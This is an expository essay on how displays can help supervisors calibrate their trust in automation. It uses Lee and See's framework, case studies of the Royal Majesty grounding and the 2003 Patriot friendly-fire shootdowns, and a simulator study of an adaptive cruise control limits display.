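# Displays that show supervisors how an automated system works and where it can be relied on

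## Supervisors, reliance and what a display can tell them

Many machines now run for long stretches while a person supervises them. An autopilot holds an airliner on course, a controller keeps a chemical process within limits, and a planning program routes a group of uncrewed vehicles. The supervisor sees little of this directly and relies on a display, which may be a dial, a screen or a sound. An ordinary display shows the state of the aircraft or plant. Some displays also show *process information* about how the automation works, namely its inputs, rules, intermediate results and limits. Some show its *context reliability*, which is how reliably it performs under present conditions rather than on average. Designers hope this information will lead people to leave the automation alone when it is right and step in when it is wrong. Lee and See give the fullest account of the reasoning behind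 such displays in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that draws on research about trust between people as well as trust in machines.

### Supervisory control

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (1984), describe it as the human activity of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. The encyclopedia article *Supervisory control* quotes a stricter definition from Sheridan, in which operators are "intermittently programming and continually receiving information" while a computer controls the process itself. A supervisor in this sense can instruct, override or replace the automation but does not control the task from moment to moment. Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues, in *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), found such jobs in chemical and nuclear plants,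 aircraft, ships, urban rail, deep-ocean robotics, manufacturing and the monitoring of hospital patients. They add that the decisions can be very costly and that good performance depends on taking in a lot of information quickly.

Air defence operators became supervisors within a working lifetime. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) trace the change in *The Human Side of Automation*, written for the US Army Research Laboratory. Gun crews once fired at whatever threatened their area. Long-range bombers and expensive missiles then forced commanders to pick the best-placed unit and fire one missile, or at most two. By the early 1980s, the Patriot missile system's software contained part of that decision logic. Its operators manage a pool of resources, whereas their predecessors worked through targets one after another. Hawley and colleagues name two recurring problems with the new role. Operators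 lose situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will follow, and they lose skills they no longer practise.

Sheridan's scale, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce, divides automation into ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6 the operator has a limited time to veto it. The upper levels matter most for display design. At levels 7, 8 and 9 the computer acts on its own, and the levels differ only in whether it informs the operator always (level 7), on request (level 8), or when the program's own logic calls for a report (level 9).

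Sheridan also separates shared control from traded control. A driver who steers while cruise control holds the speed shares control with the car. A Patriot operator who switches from semi-automatic to automatic mode to engage a ballistic missile trades control to the computer. When control is traded, a supervisor must decide when to hand over and when to take back, and must decide again whenever conditions change. The supervisor depends on the display for both steps of this decision, which the handbook chapter *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* describes as first estimating the state of the system and then deciding whether it needs any additional human skill.

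### Cognitive artifacts

Such a display is a cognitive artifact, an object made to help people think by holding, showing or transforming information. Donald Norman introduced the term in the early 1990s, and it covers calendars, maps and multiplication tables as well as screens. Hutchins, in the encyclopedia entry *Cognitive Artifacts* (1999), argues that these artifacts change the tasks people do rather than strengthen their minds. A shopper who uses a written list, for example, has the same memory as before, but she writes, carries and reads the list instead of recalling the items.

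*The Power of Representation* (Norman, 1993) describes a game in which two players take turns picking digits from 1 to 9, each digit only once, and the first to hold three digits that add up to 15 wins. Player A has taken 8, 4 and 5, and player B has taken 2 and 3. Most people have to work through the sums to find B's next move. But the digits can also be arranged in a square, with 4, 3, 8 in the top row, 9, 5, 1 in the middle and 2, 7, 6 at the bottom. Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, so the game becomes noughts and crosses, and a glance at the board shows that B must take 6 to stop A completing the diagonal from 4 through 5. The square lets people find the move by looking instead of doing arithmetic, although the rules and the position are the same.

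Professional equipment works the same way. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), Hutchins studied how airline crews slow a McDonnell Douglas MD-80 for landing. As the aircraft slows, the crew must extend slats and flaps, movable surfaces that enlarge the wing, because below a certain speed the wing in its cruising shape doesn't produce enough lift. The minimum speeds depend on weight. At 122,000 pounds they are 227 knots with everything retracted, 177 with the slats out and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees, and the landing speed with full flaps is 128. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while the workload is light, the crew finds the card for the aircraft's weight and slides small markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds around the rim of the airspeed dial. Later, in the busy part of the approach, the pilots can watch the needle approach a marker and don't have to recall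 each speed or read it off the scale.

Hutchins objects to calling speed bugs, the movable markers on the airspeed dial, a memory aid, because they don't improve the pilots' memories. The cockpit as a whole stores the speeds, and the pilots judge whether the needle is close to a bug. He also found a use that no engineer had planned. The base of one bug is about ten knots wide on the relevant part of the scale, so a pilot can check that the speed is within five knots of the target by seeing whether the needle touches the bug.

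A supervisor of imperfect automation has a similar problem. She has to remember which conditions the automation handles badly, work out which conditions hold now, and compare the two, usually while doing something else. A good display would let her see the answer at a glance. But an algorithm's reliability is hard to draw, so a display may leave it out. Norman warns that people tend to forget whatever a representation omits, or give it little weight, even though designers often omit something only because they do not know how to draw it.

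### Trust as attitude, reliance as behaviour

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, such as engaging the automation, leaving it on or following its advice. Lee and See separate the two using a scheme from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances permit. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to engage it, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also matters. In one study of a vehicle navigation aid, the aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. So if people in an experiment rate their trust more highly after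 a change of display, this does not show that they rely on the automation any differently, let alone better.

In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named the two ways reliance can go wrong. *Misuse* is relying on automation when one should not. Lee and See mention pilots who trusted their Airbus A320's autopilot and failed to take manual control as it flew the plane into a crash. *Disuse* is rejecting automation when one should rely on it, as operators in some paper mills did with automatic controllers that could have helped them. *Appropriate reliance* is using automation only when it is right or better than the alternative. Lee and See acknowledge that treating reliance as all-or-nothing is a simplification, since real automation has many modes and people can rely on it to different degrees.

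Trust and reliance affect each other because people learn what automation can do largely by watching it work. An operator who runs a pump by hand, for instance, cannot see how its automatic controller behaves. A slightly wary operator may therefore switch to manual control, see no evidence in the controller's favour and stay in manual, while a slightly less wary colleague uses the controller and comes to trust it more. In the research that Lee and See review, trust did not recover fully after a controller's reliability improved, and they suggest that one reason is that operators cannot observe the controller during manual control. Automation that only gathers information, such as a system that highlights possible targets, is easier to judge because people can watch its output without acting on it.

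### What trust rests on, and how well it fits

Lee and See sort the information behind trust into three kinds. *Performance* is what the automation does, including its record. *Process* is how it operates, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and for what range of use. For example, an aid might judge from camera images whether a harbour channel is clear. Its performance is the share of recent judgments that were right. Its process might be to look for the outlines of objects against the water. Its purpose might be to inspect the channel in fair weather.

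People draw inferences from one kind of information to another, so knowing how an aid works can help a supervisor predict how it will perform in conditions where it has no track record. A supervisor who knows that the aid works from outlines can expect trouble in fog even if nobody has ever used it in fog. Trust also tends to be steadier when it rests on several kinds of information. The strongest support in the review for telling people about limits comes from studies of faults. A small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one, and people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand, presumably because they could work around it.

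Lee and See use three terms to describe how well trust fits the automation, as distinct from how much trust there is. *Calibration* is the match between trust and capability. Overtrust exceeds capability and may lead to misuse, while distrust falls short of it and may lead to disuse. *Resolution* is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. If the harbour aid's accuracy ranges from 58% to 98% but a supervisor's confidence in it only moves between 88% and 92%, resolution is poor, even though average confidence may be about right. *Specificity* is whether the supervisor trusts the right thing. Functional specificity means trusting one mode or controller and doubting another, and temporal specificity means that trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment.

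Temporal specificity is hard to achieve through experience alone, because trust lags behind changes in capability. Lee's earlier experiments with Neville Moray on a simulated pasteurisation plant suggested that trust roughly follows a first-order differential equation. Their time-series model explained 60% to 86% of the variation in how operators relied on the automation. The simplest first-order equation for trust is dT/dt = (C − T)/τ, where T is trust, C is the level that present capability would justify, and τ is a time constant. With this equation, the gap between trust and capability closes quickly at first and then more slowly. If rain cuts the harbour aid's accuracy for half an hour and τ is several hours, the supervisor's trust will hardly change before the rain stops. She would learn too slowly from the aid's errors, but a display that shows the rain and its effect on the aid could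 give her a reason to change her behaviour before the first error.

### The advice to designers

Lee and See turn this model into two groups of recommendations about the automation and its display, which they offer as tentative. (A further group concerns culture, organisations and teams.)

The first group is about making automation "trustable", meaning that people can trust it to the right degree. Its first recommendation is to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. Designers should show the automation's past performance. They should also show its process by revealing intermediate results in a form that operators can understand, or simplify the algorithm so that it needs less explaining. They should show its purpose and range of application in terms of the user's goals, and train operators in its expected reliability and the mechanisms behind it. They should be careful with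 human-like features such as conversational speech, which can create false expectations. In the harbour, the display might reveal an intermediate result by overlaying the camera image with the outlines that the aid found. A supervisor who saw an outline around a patch of wave crests would know what had gone wrong. Later researchers grouped much of this under the term *automation transparency*, the degree to which an interface lets the operator see what the automation is doing, why, and with what expected result.

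The second group concerns how the automation's capability depends on context. Designers should reveal the context, help operators classify the current situation by how well the automation handles it, and show how past performance depended on the situation. Training should cover these topics too. Evaluators should measure calibration, resolution and specificity, especially where performance varies with conditions. One recommendation fits poorly with the others. For some time-critical decisions, the automation should have final authority because the operator has no time to read a display. A designer can present context directly, for example with a weather map, or through a *confidence display*, which shows the automation's estimate of how likely its current output is to be correct.

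The evidence behind this second group was thin in 2004, and Lee and See say that little research had addressed how to promote appropriate trust when capability changes with context. In a signal detection experiment, the display used brightness to show how reliable each information source was, and participants gave the more reliable sources more weight. Pilots divided their attention better between a display's predictions of other aircraft's paths and the raw data when they knew the display was imperfect. Training also helped air traffic controllers match their trust in decision aids to how reliable the aids were in each situation.

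Their review also gives reasons to be suspicious of any added display. People respond to how information looks as well as to its content. More realistic imagery increased people's trust in a system that pointed out targets and their reliance on its cues. Pilots were more likely to follow a system's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. A formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy. A screen full of intermediate results may similarly persuade people by looking thorough, whether or not it helps them tell when the algorithm is wrong.

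Making automation perform well can conflict with making it understandable, because high performance sometimes takes very complex algorithms, which can be extremely hard to understand. Lee and See suggest that simpler and less capable automation may sometimes be the better choice, if people know when to use it. Suppose a complex aid is right 95 times in 100, and its users accept everything because they cannot tell its errors from its successes. They get 95 right. A simple aid is right only 90 times, but its users understand it well enough to catch and correct seven of its ten errors, so they get 97 right. If they also wrongly overrule it three times, they get 94, one fewer than with the complex aid. The case for simpler automation therefore depends on how well people use their understanding of it. Lee and See leave open how far a better interface or better training could reduce the conflict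 between performance and understandability.

*Ecological interface design*, which grew out of work by Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente, is a method of drawing the physical and functional limits of a task so that people can see them directly. Lee and See connect it with the abstraction hierarchy, which the *Glossary of HCI terms* defines as a description of a work domain that links its purposes to the physical structures underneath. For a heating system, the top level would hold the purpose of keeping rooms warm, a middle level the flow of heat, and the bottom level the boiler, pump and pipes. A designer would then look for a picture that makes a failing heat flow visible. The speed bugs do something similar on a small scale by marking the wing's limits on the dial. However, Rasmussen and Vicente's method was meant for the process under control. According to Lee and See, few researchers had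 yet tried to combine it with interfaces for automation, and none had worked out how to relate a picture of the process to a picture of what the automation can do. One later attempt is a display for adaptive cruise control that shows the limits of the car's braking and radar.

### Why average accuracy is not enough

In an invented example, the harbour aid is right in 98% of cases in clear weather and 58% in rain. Clear weather makes up 80% of cases and rain 20%, so the aid's average accuracy is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%. The supervisor working alone is right 80% of the time in either weather. If she knows only the averages, she should always rely on the aid, and she will be right 90% of the time. Her trust is then perfectly calibrated to the aid's average accuracy, but it has no temporal specificity because it doesn't change with the weather.

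If she uses the aid in clear weather and her own judgment in rain, she is right in 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 80% = 94.4% of cases. Over 1,000 cases, her errors fall from 100 to 56. This gain comes entirely from knowing when to switch, since the aid and her own judgment are no more accurate than before.

The gain is also easy to lose. Taking over from the aid lowers her chance of being right by 18 percentage points in clear weather and raises it by 22 in rain. If she takes over in all 200 rainy cases, about 244 needless takeovers among the 800 clear ones would cancel the whole benefit. A display that made her doubt the aid in all weathers would bring her down to 80%, worse than having no display. Whether she should take over depends on how the aid's accuracy compares with her own. If rain blurred her view until she was right only half the time, she should keep relying on the aid at 58%, and a true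 warning that its accuracy was low would encourage her to take over when she shouldn't.

As an example of measuring results, suppose an automated system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong. With the existing display, people accept 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Accepting a correct recommendation and rejecting a wrong one both count as appropriate, so people make 64 + 12 = 76 appropriate decisions. Designers then try two new displays, both of which raise acceptance of correct recommendations to 90%. Display A also raises acceptance of wrong ones to 50%, while Display B lowers it to 20%.

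| Out of 100 recommendations | Existing display | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 64 | 72 | 72 |
| Correct but rejected (disuse) | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong but accepted (misuse) | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong and rejected | 12 | 10 | 16 |
| Appropriate decisions | 76 | 82 | 88 |

Both displays raised the number of appropriate decisions, so an experimenter who published only the bottom row would report two successes. But display A also raised misuse from 8 cases to 10. It mainly made people more willing to accept recommendations, whether correct or wrong. Acceptance of each kind rose by ten percentage points, so the gap between the two rates stayed at 40 points. Under display B, the gap widened to 70 points.

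The total doesn't show this because correct recommendations are four times as common as wrong ones. A ten-point rise in acceptance adds eight right decisions among the 80 correct recommendations and loses only two among the 20 wrong ones. Someone who accepted every recommendation without looking would score 80, which is higher than the score with the existing display, but would also accept all 20 wrong ones, the most misuse possible.

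Display A's advantage also depends on the automation staying accurate. If conditions worsen until only 40 of the 100 recommendations are correct, and people's acceptance rates stay the same, the existing display yields 68 appropriate decisions, display A 66 and display B 84. Even with the original 80 correct recommendations, display A can be worse than the existing display. It prevents eight cases of disuse but adds two of misuse, so it does net harm if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than four times as harmful as rejecting a correct one. In air defence or on a ship's bridge, the ratio could easily be higher. Experimenters therefore need to report the acceptance of correct and wrong recommendations separately to show whether a display improved reliance or only increased it.

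## Two accidents in which displays hid the automation's condition

In June 1995, a cruise ship ran aground while its autopilot followed a position that had been drifting from the true one for more than a day. In spring 2003, Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft after mistaking them for enemy missiles. Both are cases of misuse, but investigators also found faults in equipment, training and procedure, so the accidents help show what a display could and could not have contributed.

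### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The Royal Majesty left St George's, Bermuda, for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 and ran onto Rose and Crown Shoal, about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, at 22:25 the next evening. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The main account is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). According to the report, the ship was about 17 miles from where the officers believed they were, and they had missed the error for more than 34 hours. That figure seems to be counted from departure, because the satellite signal first dropped out 52 minutes after the ship left, about 33 and a half hours before the grounding.

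The officers were supervising an autopilot, the NACOS 25, made by STN Atlas. In its navigation mode, it steered along a programmed track and corrected for wind and current. To make those corrections, it had to compare the ship's measured position with the track. It could take that position from a Raytheon GPS receiver or from a receiver for Loran-C, an independent system that uses radio stations on land. The autopilot used one receiver at a time, and the crew normally selected GPS.

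The GPS antenna's cable ran exposed across the bridge roof, where someone could kick it or trip over it. After the accident, investigators found that it had separated at the antenna. Records from a device that logged course and speed from the GPS show a first interruption at 12:52, a brief recovery at 13:09 and a permanent loss from about 13:11. Without satellites, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the last known position, the compass heading and the distance travelled. The ship's dead reckoning made no allowance for sideways drift, and the wind was blowing from the east-northeast at about 16 knots. The NTSB calculated that such a wind could create a current that would carry the ship about 8 miles in 24 hours. The wind also pushed on the ship's tall superstructure. A drift of 17 miles in 33 hours is roughly half a mile an hour.

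The receiver marked the change with a one-second chirp, about as loud as a wristwatch alarm. An officer on watch would probably not have heard it, because the receiver was in the chart room behind the central console. Its screen, 3 inches high, showed SOL and DR, meaning that it had no satellite solution and was using dead reckoning, in characters much smaller than the ordinary status information. The coordinates kept the same size and format. The receiver also changed a code in its outgoing data from "valid" to "invalid" and closed a switch that could have set off an external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

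The autopilot received the estimated positions under the same label, "GP", as satellite positions. Raytheon's engineers had assumed that any connected equipment would check the validity code. STN Atlas's engineers had assumed that a GPS receiver without satellites would send blank fields or stop transmitting, and had not programmed the autopilot to read the code. Under the industry's data standard, a receiver could not identify dead reckoning as its operating mode. So the map on the central console kept showing the ship on its track, with no visible change.

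A second safeguard also failed. The autopilot did its own dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if the result differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. While the receiver had satellite signals, this compared a calculated position with a measured one. Once the receiver switched to dead reckoning, both positions were calculated from the same compass and speed log, so they agreed almost perfectly however far the wind carried the ship, and the alarm stayed silent for the rest of the voyage.

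### The checks that failed

Loran-C would have exposed the error most directly, and it gave the correct position at the grounding site. The chief officer testified that he compared it with the GPS at 17:00 and 18:00 and found the two positions about a mile apart. The NTSB found no evidence of a Loran-C malfunction and concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems. The second officer, who took over at 20:00, regarded Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed. The master required his officers to plot the position on a chart every hour, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart was bound to agree with the console map. If they kept to the schedule, they read the receiver's small screen more than thirty times while it showed SOL and DR. All the watch officers testified that they had not seen the letters, though they knew what the letters meant.

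The depth sounder's alarm might have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. It was normally set to go off when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel, but someone had left it at zero, the setting for harbours.

The buoys should also have revealed the error. At about 18:45 the chief officer picked up a radar target at roughly the time, bearing and distance he expected for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from confirming it by eye, and the GPS gave him no reason to worry. The target was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck well to the west. From about 20:30, lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights to the second officer. He never saw the next buoy in the lanes, but at about 21:45 he told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Shortly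 after 22:10, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged each report but took no action. His radar was set to a range of 6 miles, and a 12-mile setting would have shown him Nantucket. At 20:42 a fishing boat had radioed for the cruise ship at the coordinates where the Royal Majesty actually was, but they were so far from where the second officer thought he was that the NTSB considered it reasonable for him not to answer.

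The officers had some grounds for trusting the GPS. It had worked well for three and a half years, and its earlier failures had been easy to notice. When the ship's superstructure or tall buildings blocked the antenna's view of the sky, the position jumped, the radar map moved erratically and the autopilot's alarm usually sounded. The crew called this "chopping" and had a routine for dealing with it. The NTSB suggests that they came to depend on the alarm, which was meant as a backup, and stopped watching for the primary indication, the letters SOL and DR on the receiver. Since these letters also appeared whenever the position chopped, the officers may have learned to pay them little attention. The map was also detailed and convincing, and the NTSB concluded that the officers were "for all intents and purposes, sailing the map display".

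### What the console left out

The missing process information was that the position now came from speed and heading, and that the alarm was comparing two versions of the same calculation. An officer who understood the alarm would have known that its silence did not show that the position was accurate. The missing context information was how large the error could have grown after so many hours in that wind, and whether an error of that size mattered where the ship was. Being five miles off track was harmless on the open ocean at midnight but could put the ship aground near Nantucket Shoals. The officers' trust suited the GPS's average record but lacked temporal specificity, because it did not change when the receiver's capability changed.

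A better console might have labelled the position "estimated, last satellite fix 13:11 yesterday" and drawn a circle around the ship that widened by at least half a mile an hour. By the second evening, the circle would have stretched from the traffic lanes to the shoals. Plotting the Loran-C position beside the GPS position would have been even better, because it would have shown the actual error rather than a possible one. The NTSB recommended that bridge systems compare positions from independent receivers and alert the crew when those positions differ, and that critical alarms keep sounding until someone silences them.

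The autopilot's software did not read the one signal that distinguished estimated positions from measured ones, so redesigning the console screen alone would not have been enough to show the difference. The NTSB thought that a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work through how each component could fail and what would follow, would probably have uncovered the problem. A display could not have made the second officer tell the truth about the buoy, but it could have removed his reason for thinking the buoy didn't matter.

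### The Patriot shootdowns

In the 2003 Iraq war, the job of Patriot batteries was to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged the missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage. But crews also fired on two coalition aircraft, killing three airmen. In a third incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that the aircraft's crew mistook for an enemy one.

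In the better documented of the two shootdowns, on the night of 22 March, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado that had just begun to descend on its return to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry. Patriot's software classified a track by comparing its flight profile and other characteristics with stored criteria. One criterion was whether the track answered identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that sends a coded radio challenge to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they had to cover the many types available worldwide, and a descending Tornado that gave no IFF reply met them. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much tighter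 and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and their IFF challenge got no reply. The inquiry's summary doesn't mention any display of which criteria the track had met or how narrowly. The missing reply was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the battery had tried only one of the two IFF codes that coalition aircraft used. It could send encrypted Mode 4 challenges, but nobody had loaded its codes for the unencrypted Mode 1. The board thought the Tornado's IFF had most likely lost power, in which case Mode 1 might have gone unanswered too, but it still concluded that the missing codes had made the accident more likely.

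The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that training focused on generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. They were also cut off from most of the people who might have corrected them, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. According to the Ministry of Defence, the board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

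Less is public about the second shootdown. On 2 April a Patriot missile brought down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, as CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* reported. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a military investigation found that two batteries had mistaken the aircraft for an incoming Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The findings took more than 20 months to come out, yet the published summary did not explain the misidentification, as a news report in the AI Incident Database recounts. Any claim about what the display hid from a Patriot crew therefore rests mainly on the Tornado inquiry.

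### A symbol that meant less than it seemed to

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls behind the shootdowns. Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air defence units shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software were also a poor match for the conditions. Its largely automatic operation would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition sorties, more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile.

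This ratio affects how likely a missile symbol is to be correct. Suppose the software recognises every missile but also mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. In an attack with 100 missiles and 1,000 friendly flights, operators would see 101 missile symbols, and 100 of them would be real. With 9 missiles and 41,000 friendly flights, they would see 50 missile symbols, and 41 of them would be friendly aircraft. The software's error rate is the same in both cases, but a missile symbol is correct 99% of the time in the first and only 18% in the second. Judging by the two shootdowns, this hypothetical error rate is much too high for the real system. Even so, two of the eleven targets that Patriot crews fired on in the board's account were friendly aircraft.

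The battery's crew in the Tornado accident needed this kind of context information and did not have it. A display could have shown how much friendly traffic was in the area, whether the track followed a published return route, and that the battery lacked its usual data links. The missing process information was narrower. A line of text beside the symbol could have shown that the track matched on descent and heading, that it had not answered Mode 4, and that the battery had not tried Mode 1. The crew could have seen from the process information how weak the evidence was, and from the context information how often such evidence was likely to be wrong. Experiments with soldiers have tested a related idea, an aid that displays how reliably it tells friend from foe.

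But a crew with one minute can't read much, and a display could not have supplied an air picture that the battery never received. Nor could it have corrected the rules of engagement, which the RAF board found too weak to stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft in self-defence. And if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, a crew that waited for more evidence might have lost the radar and their lives. A display that made crews hesitate over every missile symbol would have replaced misuse with disuse. It would have had to raise doubt mainly about the symbols likely to be wrong.

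### How much the displays mattered

The investigators also gave a lot of weight to other causes in both accidents. The NTSB named the officers' overreliance on the automation, the company's failure to train them and the second officer's inaction alongside deficiencies in the bridge system and its procedures. Majesty Cruise Line had not bought the classroom and simulator courses that STN Atlas offered. The second officer had joined the ship on 1 May 1995 and, after three weeks of on-the-job training, stood his watches as the only officer on the bridge. Short staffing explains less, because two lookouts were on duty with him and reported what they saw. The NTSB ruled out fatigue.

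For the Tornado, the RAF board listed eight contributory factors, and Caplin (2004), the minister who announced its findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed IFF and found that the Patriot crew had followed their procedures and had not been negligent. Ding (2024) blames the way the Army acquired its software, citing a considerable disconnect between the software's users and the contractors who developed Patriot. If so, a new display acquired the same way might have suited the crews no better than the old one.

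The US Army Research Laboratory started its own assessment in early 2004, according to *Not by widgets alone* in Armed Forces Journal. A year later, Hawley and colleagues at the laboratory attributed the friendly-fire engagements to misclassified tracks. They also argued that in air defence, as in many similar jobs, nobody understood well what the supervisor's role was, how to support it or how to train people for it. If so, designers could not have been sure what to put on a better display.

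These objections limit what the accidents can prove. Even with the same console, a depth alarm set at 3 metres or regular comparison with Loran-C would probably have kept the Royal Majesty from grounding. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the Tornado's classification as a missile. Accident reports cover the occasions when reliance went wrong, so they can't show how many needless interventions a more cautious display would have caused in normal operation.

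Still, some alternatives to a better display depend on the information that was missing. The Royal Majesty's officers had a routine for bad GPS data, but it began with an alarm that never sounded. The Tornado's crew had procedures for flying with a failed IFF, but could use them only if they knew it had failed. The Ministry of Defence reports that certain power failures might not show in the cockpit. The senior officer who reviewed the inquiry therefore recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that the RAF modify the Tornado so that the cockpit warning came on for every kind of IFF failure.

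## Adaptive cruise control: showing drivers the limits of braking and radar

Adaptive cruise control holds a speed that the driver sets, and slows the car to keep a chosen distance behind any slower vehicle that its radar detects ahead. Like the Royal Majesty's officers, the driver supervises an automated system, but may have only two seconds to correct an error, while the officers had a day and a half. The system's two most important limits are that it brakes gently, so it cannot slow the car enough if the one ahead brakes hard, and that its radar can lose the car ahead in heavy rain or on a bend.

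Drivers often misjudge these limits. Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, describe an earlier experiment in which drivers failed to brake for a stationary queue because they believed the system would handle it. In another experiment, the system accelerated unexpectedly, and one third of those events ended in a collision. Looking through the windscreen is only a partial safeguard, because the gap to the car ahead often shrinks too gradually at first for a driver to notice. Seppelt and Lee therefore used ecological interface design to build a display that continuously shows the system's limits.

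### A shape drawn from three quantities

The display is a yellow shape on a small dashboard screen. Its vertical position shows time headway, the time the car would take to cover the gap to the car ahead at its present speed, so the shape sinks as the driver gets closer. Its height shows the inverse of time to collision, where time to collision is the time until the cars would touch if neither changed speed. The shape therefore grows taller as a collision gets nearer. Its width shows range rate, the difference between the two cars' speeds.

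While the driver is closing on the car ahead or matching its speed, the shape is a triangle pointing downwards, like a "give way" sign. When the car ahead pulls away, the shape turns into a trapezoid, which Seppelt and Lee meant to look harmless. Dashed lines on the screen stay fixed. One near the bottom marks a headway of about 1.5 seconds, the gap the system tries to keep. Two slanting lines mark the point at which the car needs to brake harder than 0.28 g (about 2.75 m/s²), the most the system can apply. Seppelt and Lee took these limits from a 2004 Mercedes-Benz system.

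Suppose a driver is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), 30 metres behind another car. The table compares what happens if the car ahead is moving at a steady 10 m/s and at a steady 20 m/s.

| Quantity | Calculation | On the screen | Car ahead at 10 m/s | Car ahead at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time headway | gap ÷ own speed | vertical position | 1.2 s | 1.2 s |
| Time to collision | gap ÷ closing speed | height (from its inverse) | 2 s | 6 s |
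| Range rate | own speed − other car's speed | width | 15 m/s | 5 m/s |
| Braking needed | closing speed² ÷ (2 × gap) | shape inside or outside the slanting lines | 3.75 m/s² (0.38 g) | 0.42 m/s² (0.04 g) |

The headway is the same in both cases, so a driver who judged only by distance would see no difference. But cruise control can't brake hard enough to avoid hitting the slower car, though it can easily avoid the faster one. Even if it braked at its limit immediately, it would need 41 metres to lose the extra 15 m/s. It has only 30 metres, so it would hit the slower car at a relative speed of about 28 km/h.

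A human driver could still prevent this, because the car's full brakes would give about 0.85 g, three times the system's limit of 0.28 g. If she took over after one second, with the system already braking at its limit, she would need 0.47 g, which is firm but manageable. After two seconds she would need 0.84 g, practically all the braking the car had. A display that got her to respond one second earlier would therefore turn a probable crash into a hard stop.

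The braking needed equals half the range rate multiplied by the inverse time to collision, here ½ × 15 × 0.5 = 3.75. The triangle's height and width represent these two quantities, and its area is half their product. A bigger triangle therefore means that the car needs harder braking, except where the designers' minimum sizes apply. Drivers do not have to read three values and combine them.

The display showed rain differently, because no fixed line can mark the point at which a radar will fail. As simulated rain grew heavier, the shape faded from bright yellow to pale yellow and then to grey. It froze when the radar lost the car ahead and jumped to its new position when the radar found the car again. The fading showed context reliability, a general reason for doubt, while the freezing showed an actual failure. Seppelt and Lee point out that the two kinds of limit also look different to the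 driver, who can see the brake lights of the car ahead when its braking is about to exceed what the system can handle. Rain only makes a radar failure more likely, and nothing the car ahead does shows that one has begun.

### Twenty-four drivers in traffic and rain

Seppelt and Lee tested the display on 24 drivers in a simulator, half with the display and half without. Each made four 20-minute drives, two of them with cruise control available. In the traffic drives, the car ahead sometimes braked too hard for the system. In the rain drives, the radar dropped out for between half a second and just over five seconds, and the car sped up towards 55 mph as if the road were empty. Up to 44 failures could occur in each drive with cruise control, but only while the driver had the system switched on. The failures grew more severe towards the middle of each spell of rain or traffic, and then less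 severe.

In traffic, drivers with the display braked in response to more of the failures at every level of severity, and they braked sooner than drivers without it. Their reaction time stayed much the same as failures became more severe, whereas drivers without the display reacted more slowly to the worse ones. All five collisions involved drivers without the display.

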